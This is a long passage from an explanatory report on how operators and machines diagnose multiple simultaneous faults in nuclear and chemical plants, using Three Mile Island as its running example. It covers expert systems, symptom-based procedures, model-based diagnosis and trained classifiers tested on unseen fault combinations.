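The computer's message usually came before the first ordinary alarm. In one fast case, a wrong setting for the water level, the message came after 10 seconds and the ordinary alarm after 25, with the reactor due to shut itself down at 40. Operators gained seconds when shutdown was less than a minute away, and minutes when it was five to eight minutes away. They used part of that time to check each message against the ordinary instruments before acting.

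These results are encouraging but weak. The people who built the system also ran the trial, they wanted only rough indications, and operators' response times varied widely. More importantly, the engineers had already drawn trees for all nine faults. The team also tried two faults at once and faults that were in no tree. It reports "varying degrees of success," with correct answers in most cases, but the paper gives no figures for these tests, which are the ones that matter for a normal accident.

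The team then simulated the Three Mile Island accident. Before the accident began, the screen showed that the emergency feedwater valves were in the wrong position. It later showed that the relief valve had stuck open, that the reactor water had lost its safety margin of 50°F below boiling, and that the injection pumps were not running. The crew at Three Mile Island had needed more than two hours to find the open valve. But EPRI's engineers drew these trees after the accident, when everybody knew what to look for. The test shows that a computer of the time was fast enough, but not that anyone would have drawn the right tree in 1978, when the manufacturer's own training department had the physics wrong.

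Another aid, the response tree, did less well in testing. It maps the routes by which water can reach the reactor, to help operators find one that still works when pumps, valves or power supplies have failed. *Response tree evaluation* reports an experiment in which 28 reactor operators had to line up a system to inject coolant and stop a simulated reactor from overheating. They did no better with the aid than without it, perhaps because trained operators already knew the routes well enough. The aid was meant to help with the response and left the diagnosis to the crew, so its failure is weak evidence about EPRI's system.

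Rouse and colleagues divided the assessment of a situation into smaller tasks, including thinking of possible explanations, weighing each one, and choosing between them. They found that several of the twelve aids helped with weighing or choosing, but none seemed to help with thinking of explanations, a gap that no speed test would reveal. The crew at Three Mile Island had failed at thinking of explanations, since the idea of steam in the core did not occur to them until Mehler arrived.

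### Why the diagnostic systems stayed on the margins

EPRI's engineers identified 63 possible faults in two of the plant's systems. They drew trees for 25 of these and tested nine thoroughly. They thought modelling the rest would mostly repeat work already done, which may be true for single faults. But 63 faults can form 1,953 pairs and 39,711 sets of three. Two faults that do not affect each other can each match their own tree, so such a pair does not need a new one. Pairs that do affect each other need extra work, and they are the ones that cause normal accidents.

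Feedback made the trees harder to draw. A tree runs from cause to effect, so it cannot explicitly represent a feedback loop, in which the effect also alters the cause. Meijer and colleagues admit this limitation, and the feedwater system was full of such loops. They report that the engineer who modelled the other system, which supplies cooling water to equipment, knew much less about it beforehand but found the job far simpler, because feedback mattered less there and the instruments were better. Perrow had listed feedback loops among the features that make a system complex. Here they caused the same kind of trouble for the diagnostic method that he expected them to cause for operators, which gives some support to the structural explanation.

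Rule-based systems had similar problems. *Use of computers to enhance nuclear power plant diagnosis and operator response* (1998) is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report on a 1996 specialists' meeting. The specialists warned that a set of rules that works backwards from suspected faults is in effect a decision tree, which can grow enormously and become very hard to maintain. The number of rules might rise exponentially with the number of inputs, and large systems could be too slow for a plant where conditions change by the second. One project let plant staff enter their own rules about causes and effects, but the rule language was so complex, and the checking so elaborate, that some plant engineers had to become specialists in writing rules, a job the system was meant to eliminate.

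Even a manageable system had to satisfy a regulator, and nobody knew how to prove that a diagnostic program was right. STAR's builders had independent specialists cross-check the trees, then tested them while the plant was starting up. When they were asked in Munich whether the trees were valid, they answered that this was difficult to say. Ten years later, the IAEA's *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Safety* (1990) criticized a "casual approach to system development" and suggested that the technology's future in the industry might depend on finding adequate ways to justify the software. In 1998 the IAEA still found no reliable method for validating expert systems.

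Regulators did not object to computers as such. Électricité de France, the French state utility, described at the Munich meeting a reactor protection system that relied on four independent computers with no conventional backup. A protection system has a narrow job, such as shutting down the reactor when the pressure passes a set value, so engineers can write down the right output for every input and test it. A diagnostic program cannot be tested this way because nobody can write down the right diagnosis for every combination of failures.

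Diagnostic programs remained advisers. The 1990 report rules out any system that would replace people or rank above them. The 1998 report says a safety regulator would be unlikely to accept artificial intelligence in a safety system, but it supports using it to sort alarms, detect loose parts in the reactor circuit, and monitor accidents. For an advisory system, a regulator would want to know whether it is the operator's only source of advice and what happens if the operator follows wrong advice. A system that learns must also let its owners record and control what it has learned, so a program that kept changing while in service would have difficulty qualifying.

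The specialists were thinking of hand-written rules and small neural networks. Some of their complaints don't apply to present-day AI, since nobody has to write or maintain its rules one by one. But the lack of such rules makes validation harder. An inspector could read STAR's 700 events and ask what was missing, whereas a large neural network has no such list. The regulator's question about wrong advice applies fully to these networks.

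### Treating the symptoms

Meanwhile, the industry adopted a different solution that didn't require a diagnosis. Its older emergency procedures each covered a particular event, such as a leak or a loss of feedwater. A crew had to identify the event before choosing a procedure, so a wrong diagnosis led it to follow the wrong one.

Symptom-based procedures begin with the reactor's critical safety functions, the few that must keep working to protect the core and the public. Rouse and colleagues worked through an example with six: control of radioactivity, enough water in the reactor circuit, an intact reactor vessel, cooling of the core, somewhere for the heat to go, and a sound containment building. The crew checks each function against a few readings. If one is in danger, the procedure gives ways to restore it, whatever the cause. Rouse and colleagues saw the spread of these procedures as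 an admission that the signs of an accident may be scattered across the plant and seem contradictory.

This method lets the crew act before they diagnose the fault. If the action works, it also delays the damage, giving the crew more time to find the fault. The method would have worked well at Three Mile Island, because full injection would have saved the core even with the relief valve open. In EPRI's simulation of the accident, the message that the water was too close to boiling would have been enough reason to keep the pumps running, even without the message about the valve.

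Operators therefore don't always need to understand a combination of failures to prevent an accident. This weakens an important step in Perrow's argument, that operators cannot prevent what they cannot understand. Failures can combine in countless ways, but a crew can save a reactor from a combination nobody has imagined, as long as it endangers one of the roughly six functions that people have already identified.

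Symptom-based procedures still depend on someone having understood the plant. The crew at Three Mile Island was already following a rule about a symptom when it cut back injection, and the rule was wrong because the people who wrote it had misunderstood the reactor. Symptom-based procedures move the diagnosis from the control room to an office, where engineers have months instead of minutes. That is a great advantage, but the engineers can still get the physics wrong, and then every crew that follows the procedure will make the same mistake.

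Functions can also conflict. Cold water cools the core, but a sudden chill under high pressure can crack an ageing reactor vessel. Rouse and colleagues' worked example includes a separate display of the vessel's safety margins during rapid cooling. To trade one function against another, a crew needs to know how bad each problem is, and that depends on what has failed.

Some accidents also require operators to find the fault. If reactor water leaks out of the containment building through a connected pipe, injection makes up the loss for a time, but the leaked water does not collect in the sump, where pumps could reuse it. Operators have to locate the leak and close it off before the supply runs out. Researchers gave crews an accident of this kind, and another in which the reactor lost its means of shedding heat, on the training simulators of two American plants. Up to 11 crews from each plant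 took part, in 38 runs altogether. In some runs, the procedures did not fully cover the situation, and the crews coped by working out for themselves what was happening. A training study for the NRC likewise concluded that when procedures are missing or less prescriptive, operators need skill in assessing situations and planning.

Hanauer, who worked for the NRC, had drawn the same distinction in 1982. Crews can prepare for foreseen events with procedures and training, but they have to analyze unforeseen ones as they happen, which takes a different kind of knowledge. To help with this, one of the reforms provided a shift technical adviser, an engineer who supports the crew. Hanauer lists the adviser as part of the NRC's minimum staffing. The adviser might do what Mehler did at Three Mile Island, but would already be on shift, whereas Mehler had to be phoned at home.

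Finally, a procedure can restore a function only if some of the equipment for it still works. It may list three pumps in order of preference, but all three could be disabled by a common-cause failure, in which supposedly independent parts fail for the same reason. The crew would then have to find out what the pumps had in common.

Reactors are unusually well suited to this approach because most accidents threaten the same few functions and adding water usually helps. Other plants may have no such remedy, or no symptom that operators can trust. Operators at the chemical plant whose engineer Perrow quoted already relied on a symptom, the temperature of the exit gas, but over part of the range it did not indicate the fuel pressure.

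## How does a machine diagnose several faults at once?

The diagnostic trees of the 1970s listed faults and their effects, so engineers had to anticipate any troublesome combination of faults. In model-based diagnosis, engineers instead describe how each working part behaves and how the parts connect, and a program compares this description with the live readings. When the two differ, the program calculates which parts' failures could have caused the difference. One rule can describe every valve of the same type, and engineers don't have to draw a tree for two valves failing together.

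Two papers gave the method its standard form. Reiter (1987) worked out the logic in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*. In *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, de Kleer and Williams (1987) built a program called the general diagnostic engine and tested it on many digital circuits.

### What counts as a diagnosis

Reiter starts from a description of the system, a list of its components and a set of observations. The description consists of logical statements such as "if this valve is not abnormal, it closes when it receives a close signal." It doesn't need to describe how a broken valve behaves.

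The program first assumes that no component is abnormal. If that contradicts the observations, something has failed, and the program has to give up some of its assumptions. Supposing that everything has failed would usually remove the contradiction, but it would help nobody. Reiter therefore defines a diagnosis as a set of components, Δ, for which

*description + observations + "everything in Δ is abnormal" + "everything else is normal"*

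contains no contradiction, and from which no component can be dropped. A diagnosis is "smallest" only in this sense, so one with three faults can stand beside one with a single fault.

To find diagnoses, the program looks for conflict sets, which are groups of components that cannot all be working, given the observations. At least one component in each conflict set must have failed, so a diagnosis must include at least one from every set. Mathematicians call such a selection a hitting set. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets, meaning those that would miss some conflict set if any component were removed.

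### The relief valve as an example

A much simplified version of Three Mile Island, with six components, shows how this works. It leaves out the pressurizer's heaters and the small leak that had kept the drain pipe warm for weeks.

| Component | Behaviour when it works | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | Closes on a close signal | Signal sent |
| Indicator light | Goes off only if the valve is closed | Off |
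| Drain-pipe sensor | Shows a hot pipe only if the valve is open | Hot |
| Rest of the reactor circuit | Does not leak | None |
| Pressure gauge | Shows the true pressure | Low and falling |
| Level gauge | Shows the true pressurizer level | Full |

The description also needs some physical rules. If the valve is closed and the rest of the circuit is sound, the pressure stops falling. If the pressure is low enough for the water to boil, the pressurizer can fill while the pressure falls.

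These statements and observations produce four conflict sets:

- the relief valve and the drain-pipe sensor
- the light and the drain-pipe sensor
- the relief valve, the rest of the circuit and the pressure gauge
- the light, the rest of the circuit and the pressure gauge

The relief valve and the sensor conflict because, if both were working, the valve would have closed and the sensor would show a cool pipe. Reiter's algorithm uses such conflicts to diagnose faults.

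1. Assume that everything works, and look for a conflict. Suppose the program finds the one between the relief valve and the sensor.
2. Start a branch for each member. On one branch the valve has failed, and on the other the sensor has.
3. On each branch, check whether all the remaining components could be working. If not, find a conflict among them and branch again. With the valve failed, the light and the sensor still conflict. With the sensor failed, the valve, the rest of the circuit and the pressure gauge conflict.
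4. If the remaining components could all be working, record the branch as a diagnosis.
5. Drop any branch that repeats another or contains a diagnosis already found. Work level by level, so that diagnoses with fewer faults come first.

The program finds three diagnoses: the valve and the light have failed, the sensor has failed and the circuit leaks somewhere else, or the sensor and the pressure gauge have failed. It needs seven consistency checks, although six components can be working or failed in 64 combinations.

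The list includes the stuck valve only together with a failed light, but the light at Three Mile Island had not failed. It showed the signal sent to the valve, as its designers intended. If engineers correct the description of the light, both conflicts involving the light disappear, and the stuck valve alone explains everything. The other two diagnoses still need two faults each.

An error in the physics does more harm. Suppose the engineers wrote down what the manufacturer's training department believed, that pressure and level always move together. The two gauges would then conflict, since pressure reads low and level reads full. Even with the light described correctly and no mistake in the logic, every diagnosis would include a failure of one gauge or the other, though both were working.

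### Choosing between diagnoses

Several diagnoses usually fit the readings, so de Kleer and Williams rank them by probability. Their program starts with each component's failure rate, multiplies the rates for combinations, and updates the results after every measurement. If each component in the example has a 1% chance of having failed, the stuck valve alone is 99 times as likely as either pair.

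The multiplication assumes that components fail independently. De Kleer and Williams note that the method could include dependent failures, but only with a great deal of data. At Three Mile Island, the valves on both emergency feedwater lines were shut. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being shut, the program would calculate a one-in-a-million chance that both were shut. But one maintenance crew had closed both valves for the same test, so the true chance was far higher. The method can represent common-cause failures like this one, but it can easily rank them too low.

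The program also recommends what to measure next. It calculates the entropy of the candidates, *H = −Σ p log p*, where *p* is the probability of each one. Entropy is high when many candidates are about equally likely and low when one is much more likely than the rest. The program picks the measurement that should leave the lowest entropy on average. It looks only one measurement ahead, because planning a whole sequence would take too much computation.

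Both 1987 papers use a circuit in which three multipliers feed two adders. Each adder should output 12, but the first outputs 10. Any one of three components could have caused this alone: the first adder, the first multiplier, or the second multiplier, which feeds both adders. Normal readings are informative too. The second adder's correct output of 12 rules out the second multiplier as the sole cause, because a fault there would have made both outputs wrong. The best next measurement is the first multiplier's output, since it distinguishes between the two remaining single faults.

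When several parts may be faulty, a new measurement can also rule out every current diagnosis. At this point four diagnoses fit the circuit, two single faults and two pairs. Two predict that the second multiplier outputs 6, and the other two predict 4. Reiter shows that if the output is 5, all four are wrong, and four new diagnoses with three faults each replace them. The program can make this change easily.

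### A logic program for Three Mile Island

*An Application of ASP in Nuclear Engineering* (Hanna, Trieu and colleagues, 2020) applied answer set programming (ASP), a form of automated reasoning, to the records of the accident. In ASP, a programmer writes facts and if–then rules, and a solver finds sets of conclusions that satisfy them all. Rules can also depend on the absence of something. For example, one rule in the paper recommends opening an emergency feedwater valve if it is closed and nobody has already tried to open it.

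The program described 22 components and had 20 general rules. Seven of the rules covered when an operator could take an action, nine inferred things that no instrument measured, and four inferred automatic events such as a pump stopping. The program also included a steam table, which gives the pressure at which water boils at each temperature. The researchers fed it 16 variables and eight operator actions, second by second, for the first 142 minutes of the accident.

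Two seconds into the accident, the program recommended opening the emergency feedwater valves. The crew opened them after eight minutes. At 16 seconds, the program recommended closing the relief valve and the block valve behind it. The crew closed the block valve after two hours and 22 minutes. At about 15 minutes, the program inferred that there was steam in the reactor circuit, because the pressure was 1,213 pounds per square inch, below the 1,258 required to keep the water liquid. Processing the whole record took 30 minutes on a four-processor machine, so the program could have kept up with the accident.

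It recorded that someone had tried to close the relief valve, then checked whether the pressure behaved as if the valve had closed. It did not use the indicator light, so the light did not mislead it.

Hindsight helped the program a great deal. Hanna and colleagues took their plant description and rules from reports written after the accident. They chose the 16 variables partly for their relevance to the accident and partly because data existed. The variables did not include the drain-pipe temperature or the pressurizer level, which was the reading that led the crew to cut injection. So the program never had to reconcile a full pressurizer with low pressure. But engineers could have written the warning about steam without hindsight, since they had steam tables long before 1979.

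The published output also wrongly lists both emergency feedwater valves as closed at 847 seconds, nearly six minutes after the crew had opened them, and at 1,201 seconds it still recommends opening one. The program inferred a closed valve from a low water level in the steam generator and a stopped main pump, but a steam generator that has boiled dry also has a low level while it refills. Reiter's method would have kept an open valve as a possibility if the system description allowed for refilling. This program's rules went directly from symptom to cause, much like those of the nuclear expert systems of the 1980s.

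The relief valve diagnosis may have been partly lucky too. Pressure also falls for a while after an ordinary shutdown, because the water cools and shrinks. The study covered only this accident, so it doesn't show how often the program's rules would report a stuck valve when nothing was wrong.

### The cost of combinations

A real plant has far more parts than these examples. If 1,000 valves can each be in the wrong position, there are 499,500 possible pairs and 166,167,000 possible triples. A program that took a thousandth of a second to check each combination would need about eight minutes for all the pairs, 46 hours for the triples and 16 months for the sets of four. At Three Mile Island, three valves were in the wrong position, and the crew had about two hours before the fuel began to rupture.

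Conflict sets make the search much smaller. Suppose the readings show that at least one of ten particular valves is misplaced, and also at least one of ten others. Only 100 pairs of valves can explain both facts. A third conflict set of ten different valves would leave 1,000 triples to check instead of 166 million.

Reiter's program can also limit its search to diagnoses with no more than a chosen number of faults, on the grounds that larger ones are improbable. This saves time but is risky for normal accidents, which by definition involve several failures. A program limited to two faults could not have identified all three valves that were in the wrong position at Three Mile Island. Searching in order of probability is safer than a fixed limit, provided the probabilities account for failures that share a cause.

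How much conflicts help depends on how the parts interact. De Kleer and Williams rely on engineers usually designing circuits to limit interactions, so that each prediction depends on only a few components. *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting* (Hamscher and Davis, 1987) describes two programs that handled about 2,000 and 10,000 components, mainly because the connections were sparse and ran mostly in one direction. Where effects run both ways, a single prediction may depend on much of the system, and if it is wrong, any of those parts could be at fault. If two conflicts each contained 500 of the 1,000 valves, with none in common, 250,000 pairs would remain, about half the original number.

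Perrow's interactive complexity therefore slows down a machine as well as a person. In his linear systems, conflicts are small and diagnosis is quick.

Reiter notes that if engineers can use all of first-order logic to describe a system, no procedure can always determine whether the description fits the observations. Simpler descriptions, such as switching circuits or linear equations, avoid this problem. But finding the smallest hitting set is still NP-hard, so every known method can, in the worst case, take exponentially longer as the problem grows. If each added component doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more components in the same time.

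Sometimes the list of diagnoses is too long. Ten conflicts of three components each, with no components in common, produce 59,049 minimal diagnoses, because each diagnosis takes one component from every conflict. A faster computer would print the list sooner, but an operator would still need more measurements to shorten it.

These results describe the hardest problems, and most real faults are much easier. They mean we can't guarantee that a program will always finish in time, but it may still do so for nearly every fault that occurs.

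### Faults that look the same

Some faults remain hidden however much computing power is available, because of the problem of observability. If two histories of a plant, one with a failure and one without, produce exactly the same measurements, no reasoner can tell them apart.

*Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis, 1998) uses a definition of diagnosability published in 1995. It treats a plant's behavior as a sequence of events, some recorded and some not, with failures among the unrecorded ones. A type of failure is diagnosable if, within some fixed number of events after any such failure, the record always proves that one has happened. The record proves this when every sequence of events that fits it includes a failure of that type.

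To test a design, engineers build a "diagnoser", which tracks every state the plant could be in given the events so far and labels each with the failures that would have led to it. When every remaining state has the same failure label, that failure is certain to have occurred. The plant is not diagnosable if the diagnoser can loop forever while one possible history contains the failure and another does not. Engineers can check for such loops before construction.

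Passing this test does not guarantee a diagnosis in time. The definition requires only that the delay have some limit, measured in events rather than seconds. A failure may be diagnosable only after 50 events in a plant that suffers irreversible damage after 20.

An extra sensor can separate faults that look the same or make wrong diagnoses less likely. In the relief valve example, with the light described correctly, each rival explanation requires two faults. If designers had added a sensor for the valve's true position and it showed the valve open, each rival would require three, because the new sensor would also have to be wrong. With the same one-in-a-hundred failure rates, the stuck valve would be 9,801 times as likely as each rival, up from 99 times. The gain would be smaller if the sensors shared a cable or a power supply.

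A machine can also test a diagnosis by acting and watching the result. Closing the block valve stops the leak if the relief valve is stuck open, but makes no difference if the leak is elsewhere. When Brian Mehler had the block valve shut at Three Mile Island, the leak stopped and the pressure rose, which showed that the relief valve had been leaking.

Sampath and colleagues build this idea into the plant's normal control. They show that two controllers can both meet every operating requirement while only one of them makes failures diagnosable, and they design such a controller for a simple system with a pump and a valve. For example, a valve that has jammed shut looks the same as a healthy one as long as the controller keeps it closed. If the controller tries to open the valve from time to time and checks for flow, it can detect the fault.

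Tests have risks of their own. De Kleer and Williams assume that taking a measurement does not affect the device, which is reasonable for a voltmeter reading but less so for a test that involves operating valves in a running reactor.

### Connections missing from the description

Model-based diagnosis can find a combination of failures that nobody has seen or imagined, as long as its description of the system covers the parts and their connections. This answers Perrow's complaint that the industry trained operators only on anticipated accidents. However, the program misses any interaction through a path that the description leaves out.

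*Diagnosis via Causal Reasoning* (Davis, 1983) describes the dilemma of choosing which paths between components a diagnostic program should consider. Components can affect one another through wires, heat, stray electrical effects or accidental contact. If engineers include every possible path, almost any component could cause almost any symptom, and the program can no longer narrow the search. But if they leave out one kind of path, the program will miss every fault that depends on it.

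His example is a circuit that adds 21 and 19 and gets 36. Any one of three components could explain this error. In a second test, the circuit adds 1 and 19 and gets 4, which either of two other components could explain. So no single broken component explains both results. The real fault was a bridge, an accidental connection between two neighbouring pins, which did not appear in the circuit diagram.

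Davis's program found the bridge by working through models in layers, starting with the fewest kinds of interaction and adding another only when it reached a contradiction. It also needed a description of where the parts physically were in order to propose bridges. The same idea might have helped with the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, where oil reached the engine room only because the spaces were next to each other.

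Davis suggests ordering the layers so that the program tries bridges before multiple faults, because a program that allows multiple faults can nearly always find some explanation. For the adder, it could report that two healthy components had failed together. Hamscher and Davis recommend treating an apparent coincidence of independent faults as a reason to look for a simpler explanation in a different model. This advice is hard to follow in a normal accident, where several parts may really have failed and an unknown connection may also link them.

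Reiter acknowledges that his theory cannot handle bridge faults, because it requires a fixed list of the components that might fail. *Online Model-based Diagnosis for Multiple, Intermittent and Interaction Faults*, by Kuhn, de Kleer and Liu, later extended the method to printers, refineries and factories, where several components may act on the same object and affect it jointly. But engineers still have to model the kinds of interaction that can occur.

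Engineers cannot safely leave every interaction that looks too small to matter out of a diagnostic model. Hamscher and Davis give the example of logic gates on a chip that share a power supply. No two gates noticeably affect each other through it, but all of them together may draw enough current to make the voltage fluctuate, so an engineer who checked the gates two at a time would miss the interaction.

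Davis and Hamscher (1988), in *Model-Based Reasoning*, conclude that reasoning from a model is fairly well understood, but nobody knows how to model the behaviour of complex devices or how to select the right model for a task. The quality of an AI operator's diagnosis therefore depends mostly on how well someone described the plant before the accident.

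## Can a system trained on past faults recognize a new combination?

In data-driven diagnosis, engineers collect recordings of past faults, label each with its cause, and train a program to tell the faults apart. They don't have to describe every pipe and accidental connection in the plant, but the program depends on its examples, and a new combination of faults appears in none of them.

### From sensor readings to a named fault

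In *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models*, Kim, Chae and Koo (2024) followed the usual steps to build a small classifier for a simulated pressurized water reactor.

1. They simulated three accidents: a leak from the reactor circuit, a burst steam generator tube, and a broken main steam line. Varying the size and place of the break gave 81 different runs.
2. They recorded 19 signals, including the pressure and water level in the pressurizer. They cut the recordings into 2,511 five-minute windows and labelled each window with its accident.
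3. They rescaled every signal to run from 0 to 1.
4. They trained a neural network on most of the windows from two of the accidents, adjusting its internal weights until its answers matched the labels. They kept the third accident out for a later test.
5. They tested the network on windows from the same two accidents that it had not trained on. It named all of them correctly.

The last layer of such a network produces a score for each fault on its list. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

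*probability of fault k = e^(score of k) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all listed faults*

The probabilities always add up to 100%, so they leave nothing for a fault that is not on the list. A listed fault can also get a high probability even if it fits badly, because only the differences between scores matter. With three listed faults, scores of 6, 1 and 0 give the first fault a probability of 99%, and so do scores of −4, −9 and −10. In both cases, the 99% means that the first fault fits much better than the other two.

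A more knowledgeable model has the same problem if its instructions limit it to a fixed list. In one test in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026), a large language model diagnosing a simulated chemical plant must choose one answer from a "complete list" of six, which includes normal operation.

Closed-set diagnosis assumes that every fault that occurs will be on a list of known faults. Open-set diagnosis adds the answer "none of these." Out-of-distribution detection is the more general task of recognizing that an input differs from the training data for any reason, such as a new fault, a new operating condition, or a replaced sensor.

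A compound fault is two or more faults at once. Each may be on the program's list, so "none of these" would be a poor answer, and operators would want the name of each one. Designers can allow for this by having the program answer a separate yes-or-no question about each fault. *When Industrial Faults Overlap* explains that the program then determines which abnormal components are present instead of which single pattern fits best.

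### What the training data leave out

Training examples come from plant records or simulators. Real plants have few serious faults, so their records contain few examples of each and hardly any of two faults occurring together. Simulators can produce as many examples as engineers want, but only of faults that somebody thought to simulate.

Kim and colleagues simulated reactor leaks only in the hot or cold legs, the water-filled pipes between the reactor and the steam generators. None was in the steam space of the pressurizer, so a classifier trained on these runs would have had no examples of a stuck relief valve like the one at Three Mile Island.

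Engineers can add that fault once they know about it, and other nuclear studies do include a leaking relief valve. But they cannot add every combination, and they cannot always work out what a combination will look like from the individual faults. Chae and Park's *Concept-Vocabulary Compositionality Framework for Multi-Accident Diagnosis in Nuclear Power Plants* cites Three Mile Island and Fukushima as evidence that combined failures can make a plant respond in ways qualitatively different from any single event.

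### Leaving out a whole fault

Kim and colleagues tested open-set diagnosis with OpenMax, a method that engineers can add to a trained classifier. OpenMax records the network's average output for each known accident and how far examples of that accident fall from the average. If the output for a new input is farther from the average than nearly all of those examples, OpenMax shifts the input's score to an extra "unknown" category.

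When the accident left out of training was a reactor leak or a burst tube, OpenMax classed every window from it as unknown. For a broken steam line, it classed between 37.77% and 99.06% of windows as unknown, depending on which of three common mathematical functions the network's inner layers used. Kim and colleagues leave the reason for this variation to later work. Accuracy on the known accidents fell by at most 1.43 percentage points.

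Even these results are best cases, because the researchers tried several values for OpenMax's main setting and reported the one with the highest average accuracy, which included accuracy on the supposedly unknown accident. A plant's owner could not tune a detector on a fault nobody has seen. As Kim and colleagues suggest, the owner could tune it on a known accident treated as unknown, but the resulting setting might not suit an accident that is actually new.

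OpenMax did much worse on a harder problem, the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that is a standard research benchmark. In *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*, Li, Atoui and Li (2025) trained classifiers on normal operation and 12 faults, then tested them with another fault added. The six existing methods they compared rarely rejected a known condition, but on average they classified more than half of the samples from the new fault as known conditions. OpenMax's overall accuracy was 92 to 94% when the new fault was the sudden loss of one feed, but 54 to 67% when it was a disturbance that the benchmark lists only as "unknown."

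The same fault produces different readings when the plant runs in a different mode, so a single boundary drawn around all the examples of a fault also encloses many readings that have other causes. Li and colleagues drew a separate boundary for each mode. Their method wrongly accepted 1.28% of the samples from new faults as known, and wrongly rejected 1.12% of the samples from known faults. A better method can therefore detect most unfamiliar single faults, at least in a simulator and with only three faults standing in for unknown ones.

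### Training on single faults and testing on pairs

The experiments closest to a normal accident use faults that are each familiar but have never occurred together. In *Approach to diagnosing multiple abnormal events with single-event training data*, Shin, Cho and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 15 single faults in a simulated reactor, using one minute of data from 751 signals. They then tested the networks on all 105 pairs of faults, with 49 combinations of severity for each pair, or 5,145 scenarios.

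An ordinary network correctly identified every fault that occurred alone, but found both faults in only 61% of the paired scenarios. The researchers then trained a separate small network for each fault, which raised the figure to about 79%. When they gave each small network only the signals most useful for its fault, accuracy reached 93.54%. Neither change added training data, so the improvement came entirely from dividing up the problem. Starting the second fault 30 seconds after the first made little difference.

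*Deep Metric Learning-based Multi-abnormal Event Diagnosis Approach in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2024) went further, covering 24 single faults and all 276 pairs of them. Its network turns each recording into a point in an abstract space, where recordings of the same fault lie close together and those of different faults far apart. A recording of two faults tends to land between the recordings of each fault alone. The program recognized 99.36% of the pairs as more than one fault and named both faults in 98.8%.

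| Study | Kept out of training | Result on known faults | Result on what was kept out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | One of three accidents | 98.57–100% named | 37.77–100% flagged as unknown |
| Li and colleagues, new method | One chemical-plant fault | 1.12% wrongly rejected | 98.72% flagged as unknown |
| Shin and colleagues, ordinary network | 105 pairs | 100% named | 61% with both faults named |
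| Shin and colleagues, separate networks | 105 pairs | about 100% named | 93.54% with both faults named |
| Cho and Lee | 276 pairs | 100% named | 98.8% with both faults named |

This is strong evidence that a trained system can recognize things it has not seen before. The system is also fast, since it needed only a minute of data.

But the errors are concentrated in the pairs that matter most for Perrow's argument. The accuracies that Cho and Lee list work out to 30 errors in 2,484 tests, and 17 of those errors were in just three of the 276 pairs. Each of the three pairs combined two of three faults (a leak, a blockage and an abnormal temperature) on the letdown line, which draws water out of the reactor circuit. Both faults in each pair disturb the same flow, and the program identified only 10 of these 27 cases correctly. Its wrong answers were usually other pairs of letdown faults, so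 an operator would at least have known to check that line.

Most pairs were easier because their faults did not affect each other much. Shin and colleagues kept each fault mild enough that the reactor would not soon shut itself down, and they note that such faults mostly change a limited set of signals. Two of these faults together therefore change fairly separate sets of signals. In a normal accident, one failure changes the effects of the other. Cho and Lee's list includes a leaking relief valve but not shut emergency feedwater valves, so the combination at Three Mile Island is not among their 276 pairs. Neither study tested three faults together, and Cho and Lee had not yet added noise to the signals.

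Results on real machines are less impressive. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, studied vibration recordings of 33 bearings, some with two kinds of damage. A classifier trained only on single faults and limited to one answer could not name any combination. Separate yes-or-no classifiers for each fault could, but they scored 74.80% on average, compared with 80.50% when the training data included combinations. The score is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen example with the fault above one without it, so guessing would score 50%. To compare the two approaches, the researchers set the yes-or-no classifiers to give a false alarm about one time in six, which is too often for a control room.

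Vieira and colleagues also show why published accuracies are often too high. On another set of bearings, their network scored between 54% and 77% when tested on bearings that were not in the training data, but nearly 100% when tested on later parts of the training recordings. The network had learned to recognize individual bearings as well as faults. Of 41 earlier studies that used the most popular bearing data, 40 had a design that could inflate scores in this way. The perfect score on known accidents in Kim and colleagues' study may have a similar cause. Their windows started ten seconds apart, and they split windows rather than whole runs between training and testing, so many test windows probably shared almost all their readings with a training window.

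### How many alarms would be real?

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if the event it looks for is rare. Let *p* be the share of samples taken during a novel fault, *d* the share of those that the detector flags, and *f* the share of all other samples that it flags by mistake. Then

*share of alarms that are real = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)*

Li and colleagues' simulator took a sample every three minutes, which would make 175,200 a year. Suppose a plant has one novel fault a year and it lasts an hour, or 20 samples. At their method's error rates, the detector would flag nearly all 20. It would also flag about 1,960 ordinary samples, more than five a day, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

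A stricter threshold reduces false alarms. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) allowed detectors to flag only 0.1% of normal samples. At that rate, the plant would have about 175 false alarms a year. If the detector still caught nearly every real fault, 10% of its alarms would be real.

A detector that works well on a simulator may miss disturbances in a real plant. Blakely tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on recordings from a real facility that circulates liquid sodium, adding the same kinds of artificial disturbance to both. The disturbances imitated cyberattacks, not equipment faults. On the simulator, the older statistical detectors caught everything in six of seven disturbances. On the real plant's data, detection rates fell by varying amounts, and neural networks did worst. Detectors that ranked high on one process tended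 to rank high on the other, so a simulator can help an owner choose a detector. But it cannot show how often that detector will catch a disturbance in the owner's plant.

The plant could also wait for three flagged samples in a row before raising an alarm. If mistakes were independent, this would leave about one false alarm every four years and delay each alarm by six minutes. But mistakes are not independent, because many harmless oddities, such as an unusual arrangement of pumps during maintenance, last for hours or weeks. The drain pipe at Three Mile Island had been hot for weeks before the accident.

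Such oddities would trigger even a perfect novelty detector, because they are new. If a plant has 50 harmless ones a year and one dangerous combination every ten years, only one alarm in 501 signals danger. Operators would soon learn to ignore the harmless alarms, and would probably ignore the dangerous one too.

A novelty flag is much more likely to be correct once something has plainly gone wrong. Suppose an unexplained shutdown has a one-in-20 chance of being caused by a novel combination. With Li and colleagues' error rates, a flag would raise that chance to 82%. But an alarm flood is also most likely at this point, and one more alarm at Three Mile Island would not have helped. A novelty detector would be more useful if it stayed silent in normal operation and, after a shutdown, warned the crew not to trust the automatic diagnosis.

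### Noticing, naming and acting

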